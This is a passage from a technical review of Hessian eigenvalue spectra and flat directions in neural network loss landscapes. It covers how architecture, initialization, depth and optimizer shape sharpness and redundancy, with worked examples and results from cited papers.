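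On the narrow chain's plateau, even the largest eigenvalue is close to zero, so the loss hardly changes whichever way the weights move. A wide network also has a vast number of nearly flat directions, but a small step along one of its steep directions changes its output a lot. Adding depth lowers the sharpness at initialization in the narrow chain but raises it in the wide network.

In *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) extended the analysis to classification with cross-entropy loss. They found as many very large eigenvalues as there are classes, and these were more spread out than with squared loss. The same pattern appeared within each layer's weights.

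They also show that the dependence on width comes partly from how one writes the weights. Theorists often write each weight as a standard random number divided by the square root of the width, and train that number instead. The neural tangent kernel has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Fisher matrix, up to a constant factor, and with this choice they no longer depend on the width. The gap between the average and largest eigenvalues remains, but it now grows with the number of training examples. The claim that wide networks are flatter in most directions therefore holds for the ordinary weights, but not for every way of writing them.

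### What symmetry proves about the starting Hessian

Some flat directions arise simply because a network has more weights than training examples.

Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, derives a bound that holds even with unlimited data. The network has d inputs, two hidden layers of n ReLUs each, and two outputs. It uses cross-entropy loss and He initialization. Shuffling the units within a hidden layer doesn't change the distribution of starting weights, so it doesn't change the Hessian averaged over that distribution either.

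Because of this symmetry, the averaged Hessian has exactly the same curvature along all changes to the n × n matrix of weights between the hidden layers in which every row and column of the change adds up to zero. There are (n − 1)² independent changes of this kind, so it is enough to calculate the curvature along one of them. If each input has an average square of 1, the curvature is at most 0.34/n.

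A single random draw of the weights breaks the exact equality, but Arjevani proves that most eigenvalues remain close to zero. With 10 inputs and 1,000 units per hidden layer, the network has 1,014,002 weights. With at least 95 percent probability, more than 900,000 of the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 0.1. At most 15,000 are negative. As the hidden layers get wider, the fraction near zero approaches 1.

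Some of these eigenvalues are exactly zero because adding the same amount to both outputs does not change the predicted probabilities. This gives 1,001 flat directions in this example. Most of the near-zero eigenvalues come from the much larger matrix in the middle.

This theorem is the most precise support for the claim that architecture creates flat directions before training. It requires almost no assumptions about the data, and it applies to the Hessian itself, not only the Fisher matrix. But it covers only three-layer networks, so it describes the effect of width rather than depth, and it does not limit the few largest eigenvalues. It also uses the Hessian that standard software computes, which omits the curvature that kinks in the ReLUs can add when one averages the loss over a continuous range of inputs.

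The amount of flatness depends on the starting weights as well as the architecture. If the weights start on a sphere of fixed radius instead of following He initialization, the shared curvature falls at least as fast as 1/n⁴.

### Inputs that become indistinguishable

Depth also makes a network treat different inputs alike. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, study the angle θ between the signals that two inputs produce in a ReLU network with random weights. If θ is small and the width n is large, one more layer changes it approximately according to

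ln sin²θ ← ln sin²θ − 2θ/(3π) − ρ(n),

where ρ(n) is about 2/n. In an infinitely wide network the last term is zero, and the angle shrinks in proportion to 1/depth. At any finite width, the last term makes it shrink exponentially. For two inputs that start 0.1 radians apart, the formula gives an angle of about 0.009 after 1,000 layers of infinite width, but only 0.0003 with a width of 256.

The shrinking angle helps explain the sharp directions in wide networks. When two inputs produce similar signals, changing the weights affects their outputs in similar ways. The contributions of different examples to the Fisher matrix then point in similar directions, which concentrates them in a few large eigenvalues. In the example with 1,000 units per layer, two unrelated inputs start at right angles, and the cosine of the angle between their signals rises to 0.49 after two hidden layers and 0.85 after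 nine.

Jakub and Nica also tested whether this matters for training. They trained 45 architectures on three image datasets, ten times each, and compared test accuracy with the angle their formula predicts at initialization. Architectures with smaller predicted angles tended to have lower accuracy. Each run lasted only one pass through the data, so the result may partly reflect slower learning rather than a worse final solution. Still, it is another case where the effect of depth at initialization makes training harder.

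### The Goldilocks zone

If starting on a flat saddle is bad, a point with plenty of positive curvature might be a better place to start. In 2019, Fort and Scherlis proposed that such points lie in a "Goldilocks zone", where the weights are neither too large nor too small. They described the zone as a thick, hollow shell around the origin that contains the standard initializations. In their experiments, training restricted to a random slice through weight space succeeded only if the slice crossed this zone.

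The excess of positive curvature is measured as the Hessian trace divided by the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. A million equal positive eigenvalues would give 1,000, while a saddle with equal amounts of positive and negative curvature would give 0. Multiplying the whole Hessian by a positive constant does not change this ratio, so it measures the balance of curvature rather than its size.

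*Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe, 2024) explains where the zone comes from. It considers networks in which multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by α^D, where D is the number of layers, such as ReLU networks without biases. With cross-entropy loss, the Hessian is the sum of two parts. One comes from the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs and has no negative eigenvalues. The other comes from the curvature of the network's function and has eigenvalues of both signs.

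When the weights are very large, the network becomes completely confident in its predictions and the positive part vanishes. When they are very small, both parts shrink, the positive part as α^(2D−2) and the mixed part only as α^(D−2). Halving all the weights in a five-layer network therefore divides the positive part by 256 and the mixed part by 8. Likewise, in the chain of single weights, the positive diagonal entries vanish much faster than the off-diagonal entries that create the saddle.

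However, a starting point with weights of any size can lie in the zone, because dividing the outputs by α^D before turning them into probabilities cancels the effect of multiplying the weights by α. Multiplying the learning rate by α² as well makes training follow the same path as before, apart from the scale of the weights.

The zone also doesn't reliably predict which networks will train well. Vysogorets and colleagues found that slightly increasing the starting weights of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, could ruin training even though the starting point was well inside the zone. In these failed runs, more and more of the network's outputs became zero.

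## Flat directions that come from redundancy in layered networks

A trained network can have flat directions because it has more weights than the training data can determine. Some of these directions exist in any large model, layered or not. Others arise because one layer can cancel a change made in another or be unaffected by it.

### Counting constraints

Suppose a network has p weights and fits its training data exactly. Every output on every example must equal its target, which gives n equations. The exact solutions form a surface with at least p − n dimensions, except in special cases. For example, two spheres that touch at one point give two equations in three unknowns but only one solution. In the two-weight network, p is 2 and n is 1, so the solutions form a curve, which is the valley floor.

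The same count applies to the Hessian. With squared loss, the Hessian at an exact solution is proportional to the sum of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of one output on one example. The curvature along a direction δ is zero only if every gᵢ is perpendicular to δ. The number of nonzero eigenvalues equals the number of linearly independent gradients, which cannot exceed the number of constraints, n. A network with a million weights and 300,000 constraints therefore has at least 700,000 zero eigenvalues at every exact solution, regardless of which optimizer found it.

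Rescaling the layers turns the Hessian H at a minimum into DHD, where D is an invertible diagonal matrix. This changes the size of the eigenvalues, and therefore the sharpness, but not how many of them are zero.

The counting argument depends on how many weights and constraints a model has, not on whether it has layers. A linear regression with a million weights and 300,000 examples has at least 700,000 flat directions. When the constraints outnumber the weights, the argument no longer guarantees any.

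### Examples that the network no longer distinguishes

Layers can create more flat directions by making some of the constraints redundant. Suppose m training examples produce identical signals at some hidden layer. Every later layer then computes the same values for all m examples, so for each output, their gradients have the same entries for the later weights and can differ only in the q entries for the weights before that layer. These m gradients therefore span at most q + 1 dimensions.

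If 100 examples merge after a part of the network with 20 weights, at most 21 of their 100 constraints are independent. The Hessian then has at least 79 more zero eigenvalues than counting constraints alone guarantees. If the examples merge because every ReLU in a layer is off, their gradients on the earlier weights are zero, and only one constraint remains. Merging early usually removes more independent constraints because fewer weights come before the merge.

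A network that discards the differences between its inputs therefore tends to have flatter solutions. But flatter solutions don't necessarily discard these differences. In the model f = wx, for example, the inputs 1 and 2 have parallel gradients, so one constraint is redundant, but the model still gives them different outputs. The argument also doesn't show that training will prefer solutions that discard more.

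### Symmetries and inactive units

The rescaling symmetry applies to every hidden ReLU separately, so a layer of 100 ReLUs contributes 100 flat directions. A linear layer of the same width contributes 10,000, because any invertible 100 × 100 matrix can be applied to its output and canceled in the next layer.

These symmetries follow curves, so a straight step tangent to one eventually changes the output. At (1, 1) in the two-weight network, the flat direction is (1, −1). Raising the first weight by t and lowering the second by t gives an output of (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t². The loss has zero curvature in this direction at (1, 1), but at t = 0.5 the output has fallen from 1 to 0.75.

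When a ReLU is off for every training example, the training loss is flat along straight lines in its weights. Its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the loss, and its incoming weights can move until the unit switches on for some example.

*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) shows that in deep linear networks, the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues grows with the sum of the hidden widths, whereas the number of weights grows with the sum of their squares. Doubling every hidden width therefore roughly doubles the number of directions with curvature and quadruples the number of weights. The paper's bounds on the number of nonzero eigenvalues hold at initialization and during training, and numerical tests on ReLU and tanh networks agree with them. The paper presents this flatness as a result of composing layers, separate from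 the choice of optimizer or regularizer. Singh, Hofmann and Schölkopf prove similar bounds for convolutional networks with linear activations in *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks*.

### How a network responds to a change in its weights

Zero eigenvalues describe only very small steps. Lanzillotta and Hofmann ask how far the weights can move, and in how many directions, before the outputs on a given dataset change. The convex regions they construct, or "flat oceans", exclude the curved rescaling symmetries because the outputs must also stay the same along every straight line between two points in a region.

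They split the change in the outputs, ΔF, into three parts. For a displacement δ of the weights,

ΔF(δ) = Jδ + P(δ) + A(δ).

J contains the gradients of all the outputs, so Jδ is the usual linear approximation. P contains products of changes in different layers, calculated with every unit's slope held fixed. A is the remaining effect of changes in those slopes. In a ReLU network, A is zero until a unit switches on or off for some example.

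In the two-weight network, changing the weights by a and b changes the output by

(w₂a + w₁b) + ab.

The bracketed expression is the linear part, and ab is the interaction between layers. The network has no activation function, so there is no third part. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found that the interaction between layers accounted for most of the nonlinear response to small changes in both trained and untrained image classifiers.

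The interactions matter because two changes that each leave the output unchanged can alter it when made together. For example, when both weights are zero, changing either one leaves the output at zero, but changing both does not. A larger example is a network trained on 1,000 images with ten outputs each. Each of its two hidden layers had 16,512 weights and faced 10,000 constraints. Subtracting the constraints from the weights guarantees at least 6,512 free directions in each layer, and the measured number was exactly that. But when the layers had to be free to change together, only 6,719 or 7,999 directions remained across the two hidden layers and the output layer combined, depending on which layer was considered first.

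### Three sources of free directions within a layer

If only one layer changes, there are no products between layers, and the problem becomes linear. Let M be the change in that layer's weight matrix, hᵢ the signal that enters the layer for example i, and Dᵢ the map that carries a change in the layer's units through to the outputs. The outputs stay the same, at least until a unit switches, if

DᵢMhᵢ = 0 for every example i.

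One way to satisfy this is to change only how the layer responds to signals it never receives. If the incoming signals span only part of the input space, M can act on the rest in any way, however large the change.

M can also produce changes that don't affect the later layers' outputs on any example, for instance when it alters the incoming weights of a unit that is always off.

The remaining freedom comes from combinations of incoming signal and output unit that never occur on the same example. Suppose M is a 2-by-2 matrix and there are two examples. In the first, the incoming signal is (0, 1) and the output depends only on the first unit. In the second, the incoming signal is (1, 1) and the output depends only on the second unit. The incoming signals span both dimensions and the outputs use both units, so neither of the other sources applies. The only constraints are M₁₂ = 0 and M₂₁ + M₂₂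 = 0, so two of the four degrees of freedom remain.

For a layer with u units and v inputs, including the constant input for the bias, the three contributions are

u(v − r) + r(u − s) + (rs − rank).

Here r is the number of dimensions the incoming signals span, s is the number of dimensions of the layer's output that later layers use on at least one example, and "rank" is the number of independent constraints.

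The last term is zero in a linear network, where every example passes through the same later layers. In ReLU networks it comes mainly from selective units, which are active on only some examples. Only those examples constrain a unit's incoming weights, and they may leave some directions unconstrained.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured these sources in networks with three hidden layers of 128 ReLUs, trained with Adam on 60,000 MNIST images. Their measurements used 10,000 of the images with ten outputs each, which gives 100,000 constraints on 67,210 weights, so the counts alone do not guarantee any free directions. Once the networks had fitted the data well, free directions still made up 16 to 64 percent of the weights in the second and third hidden layers. Signals that the layer never received accounted for only 0 to 7 percent. In the second layer, missing combinations supplied 76 to 91 percent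 of the free directions.

### How much of this exists before training

The table shows how the number of free directions grew, averaged over three runs. A unit counts as inactive if it is off for all 10,000 images.

| Stage of training | Free directions, layer 2 | Free directions, layer 3 | Inactive units, layer 2 | Inactive units, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% training accuracy (epochs 40–50) | 21.5% | 47.5% | 4 | 27 |
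| Mean squared error below 0.0001 (epochs 50–61) | 23.8% | 55.1% | 6 | 35 |
| Epoch 500 | 62.7% | 90.9% | 47 | 80 |

None of the 384 hidden units was inactive at initialization in any of the runs, and at most one was inactive after the first epoch or two. The architecture guarantees one rescaling direction per hidden unit from the start, but these are only 384 of the 67,210 directions, and they are curved. By epoch 500, the second and third layers together had about 25,400 free directions.

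Most of the late growth in free directions came from units becoming inactive. When the networks first reached 99.9 percent accuracy, inactive units and the unused signals they leave behind accounted for about 10 to 20 percent of the free directions in the second layer. By epoch 500, they accounted for around 60 percent in the second layer and 85 percent in the third.

Training therefore creates most of this space, although the architecture makes it possible, since a ReLU can switch off and a later layer's output can be unaffected by changes in an earlier one. These experiments don't show whether every optimizer would create the same amount, because all the networks in the table used Adam with the same learning rate. The term "inherited" better fits the many small but nonzero eigenvalues, which Arjevani's theorem already guarantees at initialization for wide three-layer networks.

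Once a direction becomes free, it usually stays free. The free directions at 99.9 percent accuracy lay 99.3 to 99.9 percent within the larger space of free directions at epoch 500. Lanzillotta and Hofmann have no explanation for this persistence.

Training also made the network treat images of the same digit alike, as expected from the argument about merged examples. At epoch 500 in one run, grouping the images by how changes in the third layer affected the outputs produced 11 groups that matched the digit labels almost perfectly. Ten groups formed the same way explained 62 percent of the missing combinations in that layer, compared with 7 percent for random groups of the same sizes. This fits the idea that discarding differences within a class creates flat directions, but it does not prove that one causes the other.

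### Width, depth and data

Wider networks had more free directions at the end of training. In the second hidden layer, the share of free directions at epoch 500 rose from 6.7 percent with 32 units per layer to 87.9 percent with 256. But among networks that had just reached 99.9 percent accuracy, the share was 13.0 percent with 64 units, 21.5 percent with 128 and 17.6 percent with 256. Wider networks reach that accuracy sooner, so they have more time afterward to lose active units before epoch 500. Part of the apparent effect of width may therefore come from this extra training.

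Depth did not add free directions evenly.

| Hidden layers | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.9% | | | |
| 3 | 62.7% | 90.9% | | |
| 4 | 14.3% | 73.4% | 95.2% | |
| 5 | 0% | 37.6% | 91.1% | 96.9% |

At epoch 500, with 128 units per layer, adding layers increased the total number of free directions but lowered their average share, from about 80 percent with two hidden layers to 56 percent with five. In the deepest network, every weight in the second layer mattered. These results fit poorly with the simple version of the architectural explanation, in which each added layer makes the whole network more redundant.

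For a fixed network, extra images can only remove free directions. But when Lanzillotta and Hofmann tested two networks on the same 1,000 images, the one trained on all 60,000 images had more free directions in its hidden layers than the one trained on only those 1,000. The larger dataset led to a more redundant solution, which again suggests that redundancy depends on what the network learned rather than on how many weights it has.

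Most of the free directions also remained free on new images. At epoch 500, 93.8 to 99.0 percent of those in the second and third layers remained when the set of images was doubled, but those in the first hidden layer disappeared on a larger set.

### How far the flat regions extend

Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured these distances in smaller networks with 64 units per hidden layer and 25,418 weights. At epoch 500, the flat regions averaged about 4,100 dimensions. Along the median direction in these regions, the weights could move a distance of 1 before the outputs changed by more than 0.001. Along a generic direction, the distance was about 0.003, which gives the 300-fold difference mentioned earlier.

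A distance of 1 is about 2 percent of the length of the weight vector, so the regions extend far compared with the distances in generic directions, but not compared with the size of the weights. Units switching on or off create the edges of these regions. Some units switched at distances of 0.03 to 0.3, well before the outputs changed noticeably, because later layers suppressed the effect. These figures come from randomly sampled directions, so the distance in the worst direction could be much shorter.

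The flat regions contained almost all the directions in which the Hessian's eigenvalue was zero to within numerical precision. Rescaling symmetries explained far fewer of these directions. When these networks first reached 99.9 percent accuracy, they had 192 rescaling directions, while the flat regions had 3,036 to 3,621 dimensions.

Many more directions were nearly flat. At epoch 500, about 34 percent of the Hessian's eigenvalues were smaller than 10⁻⁸ in size, and 91 percent were smaller than 10⁻⁴. The weights could move about as far along random mixtures of directions below the lower cutoff as they could in the flat regions. With the higher cutoff, the distance fell to 0.5. The number of near-zero eigenvalues depends heavily on the cutoff, but even with the higher one, the weights can move much further than usual.

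Exact flatness depends on the activation function. Networks with GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, had many approximately free directions but no clearly exact ones, because a smooth unit rarely has a slope of exactly zero. In the third layer, the outputs stayed within the tolerance up to a distance of 1 in every sampled direction, but exceeded it at a distance of 10.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann also examined the last layers of a larger vision transformer, where they constructed 6,190 exact free directions among about 4.8 million weights. Roughly half of these exist because layer normalization removes any shift common to all its inputs, a property of the architecture that training cannot change. A counting argument guarantees at least 1.9 million free directions in the first of those layers on 10,000 images, but it does not show how far they extend or whether they can be combined with changes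 in other layers.

### Channels that look like flat minima

Some solutions that look flat are not minima. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) studied the landscape around duplicated units. If a network is at a point where the gradient is zero, and one hidden unit with output weight a is replaced by two copies with output weights γa and (1 − γ)a, the network computes the same function for every γ and the gradient is still zero. Duplication therefore creates an infinite straight line of equal loss, which usually consists of saddle points.

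Martinelli and colleagues found channels that run alongside these lines. In a channel, the incoming weights of two units become more and more alike while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that the network appears to have reached a flat minimum.

The two units together can compute something that neither computes alone. If σ is the activation function and ε is the small difference between their inputs, they approximate

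(σ(z + ε) − σ(z − ε))/(2ε),

which approaches the slope of σ at z as ε shrinks. The output weights must grow like 1/ε to keep this quantity finite. Because ε also depends on the network's input, the pair ends up computing a gated linear unit, in which the slope of σ controls how much of a linear signal passes through.

In small networks trained on regression tasks, gradient descent, SGD and Adam all reached such channels with substantial probability when starting from ordinary random weights. This is good evidence that the structure comes from the layered network rather than from a particular optimizer. But the channels were flatter than ordinary minima only in their flattest direction. Their largest Hessian eigenvalue was higher, and it kept rising as the weights moved further along the channel.

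### Different mechanisms within one flat region

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) show in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* that a flat region can contain networks that work quite differently inside, although redundant weights may suggest many copies of the same solution. They trained five recurrent networks of 64 units to remember the last nonzero signal on each of three inputs. They then moved the weights in small steps along nearly flat directions, correcting any change in the outputs and recalculating the Hessian when necessary.

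The original networks stored the eight possible memories as eight fixed points, which are internal states that do not change without input. After a long walk with no particular target, one network no longer had these fixed points. Its internal state kept drifting within eight separate regions, but its outputs were still correct. Other walks were designed to make the networks differ internally as much as possible. One of them led to a network that did the task equally well but recovered less well when its internal state was disturbed.

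The Hessian of the original networks had a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. Its participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², was about 23 in networks with 4,611 weights. This ratio equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues when they are all the same size. A few directions therefore contain most of the curvature, but the other 4,588 eigenvalues are not necessarily zero. Huang and colleagues also used a loss that measures deviation from the original network's outputs instead of from the correct answers.

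### What redundancy leaves open

The number of flat directions does not limit the sharpness. Every minimum of the two-weight network has one flat direction, however sharp it is. The bounds for deep linear networks restrict how many eigenvalues are nonzero but not how large they are. If a network with a million weights had 999,999 eigenvalues of zero and one of 25, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would still be unstable.

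## How depth and starting weights fix the sharpness of the solution

The depth of a linear network sets a lower limit on the sharpness of its solutions. When the training steps are small, the starting weights largely determine how far above that limit the final sharpness is.

### A floor that rises with depth

In a chain of m weights with target y and loss ½(y − w₁w₂···w_m)², the Hessian at a minimum has one nonzero eigenvalue,

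λ = y²(1/w₁² + 1/w₂² + … + 1/w_m²).

The weights must multiply to y, which fixes the product of the terms in the bracket. A sum of positive numbers with a fixed product is smallest when they are all equal, so every minimum has a sharpness of at least m|y|^(2−2/m). With a target of 1, this lower bound is m.

Mulayoff and Michaeli proved a similar result for full weight matrices. They assume that the inputs are whitened (their components are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1) and that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. Let σ be the largest gain of the target map, meaning the most that it stretches any input. No minimum then has a sharpness below

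2m·σ^(2(1−1/m)).

With two layers and σ = 1, this floor is 4. The two-weight network has a floor of 2 because its loss includes a factor of ½.

When σ is 1, each extra layer raises the lower bound on the solution's sharpness by 2. Depth has the opposite effect on a narrow network at initialization, where multiplying many small weights pushes the sharpness toward zero. At a solution, the product of the layers must reproduce the target, so it cannot be tiny. Changing any of the m layers then changes the output, and these m effects add up in the direction of greatest curvature.

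Adding layers can reduce the lowest sharpness a solution can have. For σ = 0.1, this minimum falls from 2 with one layer to 0.4 with two and 0.25 with five. It then rises again, but gets back to 2 only at about 95 layers. The claim that solutions become sharper with depth holds when σ is at least 1, or when the network is deep enough.

The floor also limits the learning rate η, because gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. With σ = 1, the learning rate can be at most 1/m. Mulayoff and Michaeli also found that in ReLU networks trained to denoise images of handwritten digits, the highest learning rate that worked fell roughly as 1/m, and the sharpness of the flattest solutions grew roughly in proportion to m.

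*Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (Marion and Chizat, 2024) removes the whitening assumption for networks with one output. Let w* be the coefficients of the best linear fit, and a the average square of the inputs along the direction of w*. The floor on sharpness is then at least 2ma‖w*‖^(2−2/m), and this bound becomes exact as depth grows. In the experiments, training succeeded only at learning rates below the limit implied by this floor. Below that limit, training succeeded from a wide range of starting points, including some with initial sharpness far above 2/η.

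### The start determines the end

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In the two-weight network with a target of 1, it changes the weights at the rates

dw₁/dt = (1 − w₁w₂)w₂

dw₂/dt = (1 − w₁w₂)w₁.

Therefore, w₁² and w₂² grow at the same rate, 2w₁w₂(1 − w₁w₂), so the imbalance w₁² − w₂² never changes. Because this imbalance fixes the sharpness on the valley floor, the starting weights alone determine the final sharpness.

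As in the label-noise example, each step with a finite learning rate η multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²e², where e is the output error. The table shows the effect on two starting points.

| Start | Training | Final weights | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.05) | gradient flow | (1.00, 1.00) | 2.00 |
| (3, 0.1) | gradient flow | (3.02, 0.33) | 9.21 |
| (3, 0.1) | learning rate 0.1 | (3.01, 0.33) | 9.17 |
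| (3, 0.1) | learning rate 0.3 | (1.51, 0.66) | 2.71 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the endpoint of gradient flow is stable and training ends very close to it. A learning rate of 0.3 lowers the stability threshold to 6.67, which makes that endpoint unstable. The output then jumps from 0.3 to 2.2, −1.0, 3.3 and −0.7 before it settles near 1. These large errors reduce the imbalance from 8.99 to 1.82.

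In the first three rows, the sharpness above the floor, labeled algorithm-chosen in the earlier split, comes almost entirely from the starting weights. The learning rate determines this sharpness only when gradient flow would reach a minimum too sharp to be stable.

In *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023) study chains of any depth. At each step of gradient descent, they consider the sharpness of the solution that gradient flow would reach from the current weights. They prove that, for a large set of starting points and learning rates, this projected sharpness never increases, even though the sharpness at the current weights can rise and fall erratically in the same run.

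Training ends close to the threshold of 2/η if the loss is already small when the projected sharpness drops below it, because the projected sharpness then hardly falls any further. In the run with a learning rate of 0.3, the loss was still 2.6 at that point, so the final sharpness ended far below the threshold of 6.67.

The same pattern appeared in a fully connected network and a VGG network trained on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, and in a residual network trained on 100. Kreisler and colleagues calculated the projected sharpness every 100 steps by simulating gradient flow until the loss was nearly zero. The projected sharpness fell steadily to the threshold, apart from occasional slight increases early in training. They used such small datasets because each simulation takes a lot of computation.

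### Conservation laws

Quantities that gradient flow leaves unchanged for every dataset are called conservation laws. In a deep linear network, one such quantity for each pair of consecutive weight matrices is

W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} − W_kW_kᵀ.

For two single weights, this reduces to w₂² − w₁². Weight matrices are balanced when it is zero for every pair of layers.

In a ReLU network trained by gradient flow, the squared length of each hidden unit's incoming weights minus the squared length of its outgoing weights stays constant. This follows from the rescaling symmetry. Rescaling a unit leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in the rescaling direction. That is also the direction in which this difference changes fastest, so gradient flow cannot change it.

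Josz shows that these quantities can also be used to find flat minima. In the two-weight network, suppose the weights move in the direction that reduces (w₁² − w₂²)² fastest, regardless of the loss. Their product stays constant, so from a minimum they move along the valley floor to the flattest point. In matrix factorization, where two matrices must multiply to a given target, Josz proves that the corresponding motion always ends at a flattest minimum.

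Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) worked out the conservation laws for the building blocks of modern networks, including convolutional and attention layers, in *Transformative or Conservative?*. They count the laws by finding the number of dimensions, k, that gradient flow can explore around a point in weight space when the dataset is free to vary. A network with p weights has p − k independent laws around that point. The two-weight network has p = 2 and k = 1, so the imbalance is its only law.

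Residual networks add a block's input to its output, which leaves the laws within the block unchanged. But in convolutional residual networks, no law connects the last layer of one block with the first layer of the next. A balanced start therefore constrains these networks less than it constrains a plain linear chain.

Practical training follows the conservation laws only approximately. Marcotte and colleagues prove that under SGD, the error in a conserved quantity scales with the square of the learning rate, as it does in the two-weight formula. Weight decay shrinks the imbalance exponentially, and label noise can also erase the influence of the starting weights.

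Changing the optimizer can remove the conservation laws. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version of Adam in which all the weights move at the same speed. In numerical tests, two-layer linear networks had no conservation laws under this optimizer unless each layer was a single weight, in which case |w₁| − |w₂| stays constant. Starting from (3, 0.1), the final sharpness would then be 2 + 2.9² = 10.41, compared with 9.21 under gradient flow.

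### Starts that lead to flat solutions

Each layer of a linear residual network adds a linear correction to its input. The corrections commonly start at zero, so every weight matrix starts as the identity. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that if the inputs are whitened and the network has as many outputs as inputs, any minimum that gradient flow converges to from this start is one of the flattest.

This happens because identity matrices are balanced and gradient flow keeps the layers balanced. At a solution, all the layers therefore have the same gains, which line up so that they multiply from layer to layer. The largest gain of each layer is then σ^(1/m), and Mulayoff and Michaeli show that any solution with this property reaches the floor.

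The result does not guarantee that training finds a solution. If the two-weight network starts at (1, 1) with a target of −1, the weights stay equal, so their product can never be negative. They shrink toward the saddle at (0, 0). A positive definite target matrix excludes such cases. With such a target and σ = 1, gradient descent provably reaches a flattest minimum at learning rates up to 1/(2m), which is half the highest rate at which any minimum is stable.

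Small random starting weights also lead to fairly flat solutions, because their imbalances are small. Marion and Chizat prove this for linear networks with one output and more training examples than inputs. Under gradient flow, the final sharpness is at most 4Λ/λ times the floor, where Λ and λ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix. For whitened inputs, it is at most four times the floor.

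Each weight matrix in these solutions has one large gain, which is nearly the same in every layer, and its other gains stay close to zero. The sharpness starts near zero and ends at a value proportional to the depth, so it rises a lot even though training moves toward one of the flatter solutions.

The theorem requires extremely small starting weights. With ten layers, the squared entries of each weight matrix must add up to less than about 0.000003. By comparison, Xavier initialization would give a 5 × 5 layer a total of about 5.

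For linear residual networks, Marion and Chizat prove a similar bound when the corrections start at random values of a more usual size. The ratio of the final sharpness to the floor does not grow with width or depth. But the constant in the proof is greater than 4,000, so the theorem is more informative about how the sharpness scales than about its actual value.

They trained ten-layer networks on 50 examples with five inputs each. When the starting weights were small, the final sharpness was close to its lower bound and did not depend on the learning rate η. Larger starting weights led to sharper solutions until the final sharpness leveled off at 2/η. This matches the critical learning rate that Matveev and colleagues found in nonlinear networks.

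*On the Relationship Between Small Initialization and Flatness in Deep Networks* reports that smaller starting weights also led to a lower Hessian trace under SGD. The networks reached zero training error at every starting scale, but those with small starting weights often generalized better. The experiments covered deep linear networks for low-rank matrix recovery and nonlinear networks for classification.

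### The exact sharpness of any solution

Mulayoff and Michaeli could calculate the sharpness of the flattest minima, but considered an exact formula for every minimum intractable. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found one. For a network with m layers and whitened inputs, let B_k be the product of the layers before layer k, and A_k the product of the layers after it. At any solution, the sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of

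2 Σ (B_kᵀB_k) ⊗ (A_kA_kᵀ),

where the sum runs over all the layers and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other.

The formula is easier to read when all the weight matrices are diagonal. Each pair of an input j and an output i then has its own curvature,

2 Σ b_k(j)² a_k(i)²,

where b_k(j) is the gain of input j on its way to layer k, and a_k(i) is the gain from layer k to output i. The sharpness is the largest of these values. A layer contributes a lot if the signal reaching it is strong and the later layers amplify its output.

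With two layers, the formula reduces to twice the sum of the squares of the layers' largest gains. A solution is flattest when each layer's largest gain is √σ, a condition Josz found independently. This condition does not fix the smaller gains, so the flattest solutions need not be balanced.

Kamber and Parhi give an example in which the target is a diagonal matrix with entries 11, 2 and 1. One solution uses diagonal layers with entries (√11, 2/3, 1) and (√11, 3, 1). Its sharpness is 44, the lowest possible, even though the middle entries are very unequal. Its Hessian trace is about 201, compared with 168 for the balanced solution. It is therefore one of the flattest solutions when flatness is measured by sharpness, but not when it is measured by the trace.

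Kamber and Parhi also tested the formula by starting gradient descent within 10⁻¹² of a solution in a three-layer network. The weights converged when the learning rate was below 2 divided by the calculated sharpness. Above that threshold, they escaped and usually settled at another minimum, unless the learning rate was very high.

Their result applies to squared loss and linear layers. Every solution in this setting computes the same function, so the formula cannot show whether flatter solutions generalize better.

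### How depth splits the nonzero eigenvalues

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) show in *Depth, Not Data* that depth can split a trained network's Hessian eigenvalues into a few large ones and many small ones, even when the data varies equally in every direction. Researchers usually attribute this split to the data, because inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

They study a linear network with m layers, whitened inputs, and a target that passes on r input directions with a gain of 1 and ignores the rest. The network starts balanced and lined up with the target. After training, the Hessian has r² eigenvalues close to m, a larger or smaller group close to 1, and zeros. (Their loss includes the factor ½.)

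The formula for diagonal layers shows where the two values come from. If the target uses both an input direction and an output direction, a change in any layer can strengthen the connection between them, so the curvature is m. If it uses only the output direction, only a change in the first layer can connect the two, and the curvature is 1. If it uses only the input direction, only a change in the last layer can connect them, and the curvature is again 1. If it uses neither, no change in a single layer can connect them, and the curvature is zero.

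One of the networks Deng and colleagues simulated has 10 inputs, 16 outputs, three layers of weights and 20 units in each hidden layer. Its target uses four directions. Of the 920 eigenvalues, 16 end up close to 3, 72 close to 1 and the other 832 at zero. The ratio between the two nonzero values followed the depth in simulations with two to seven layers, and also when they applied a tanh function after each layer.

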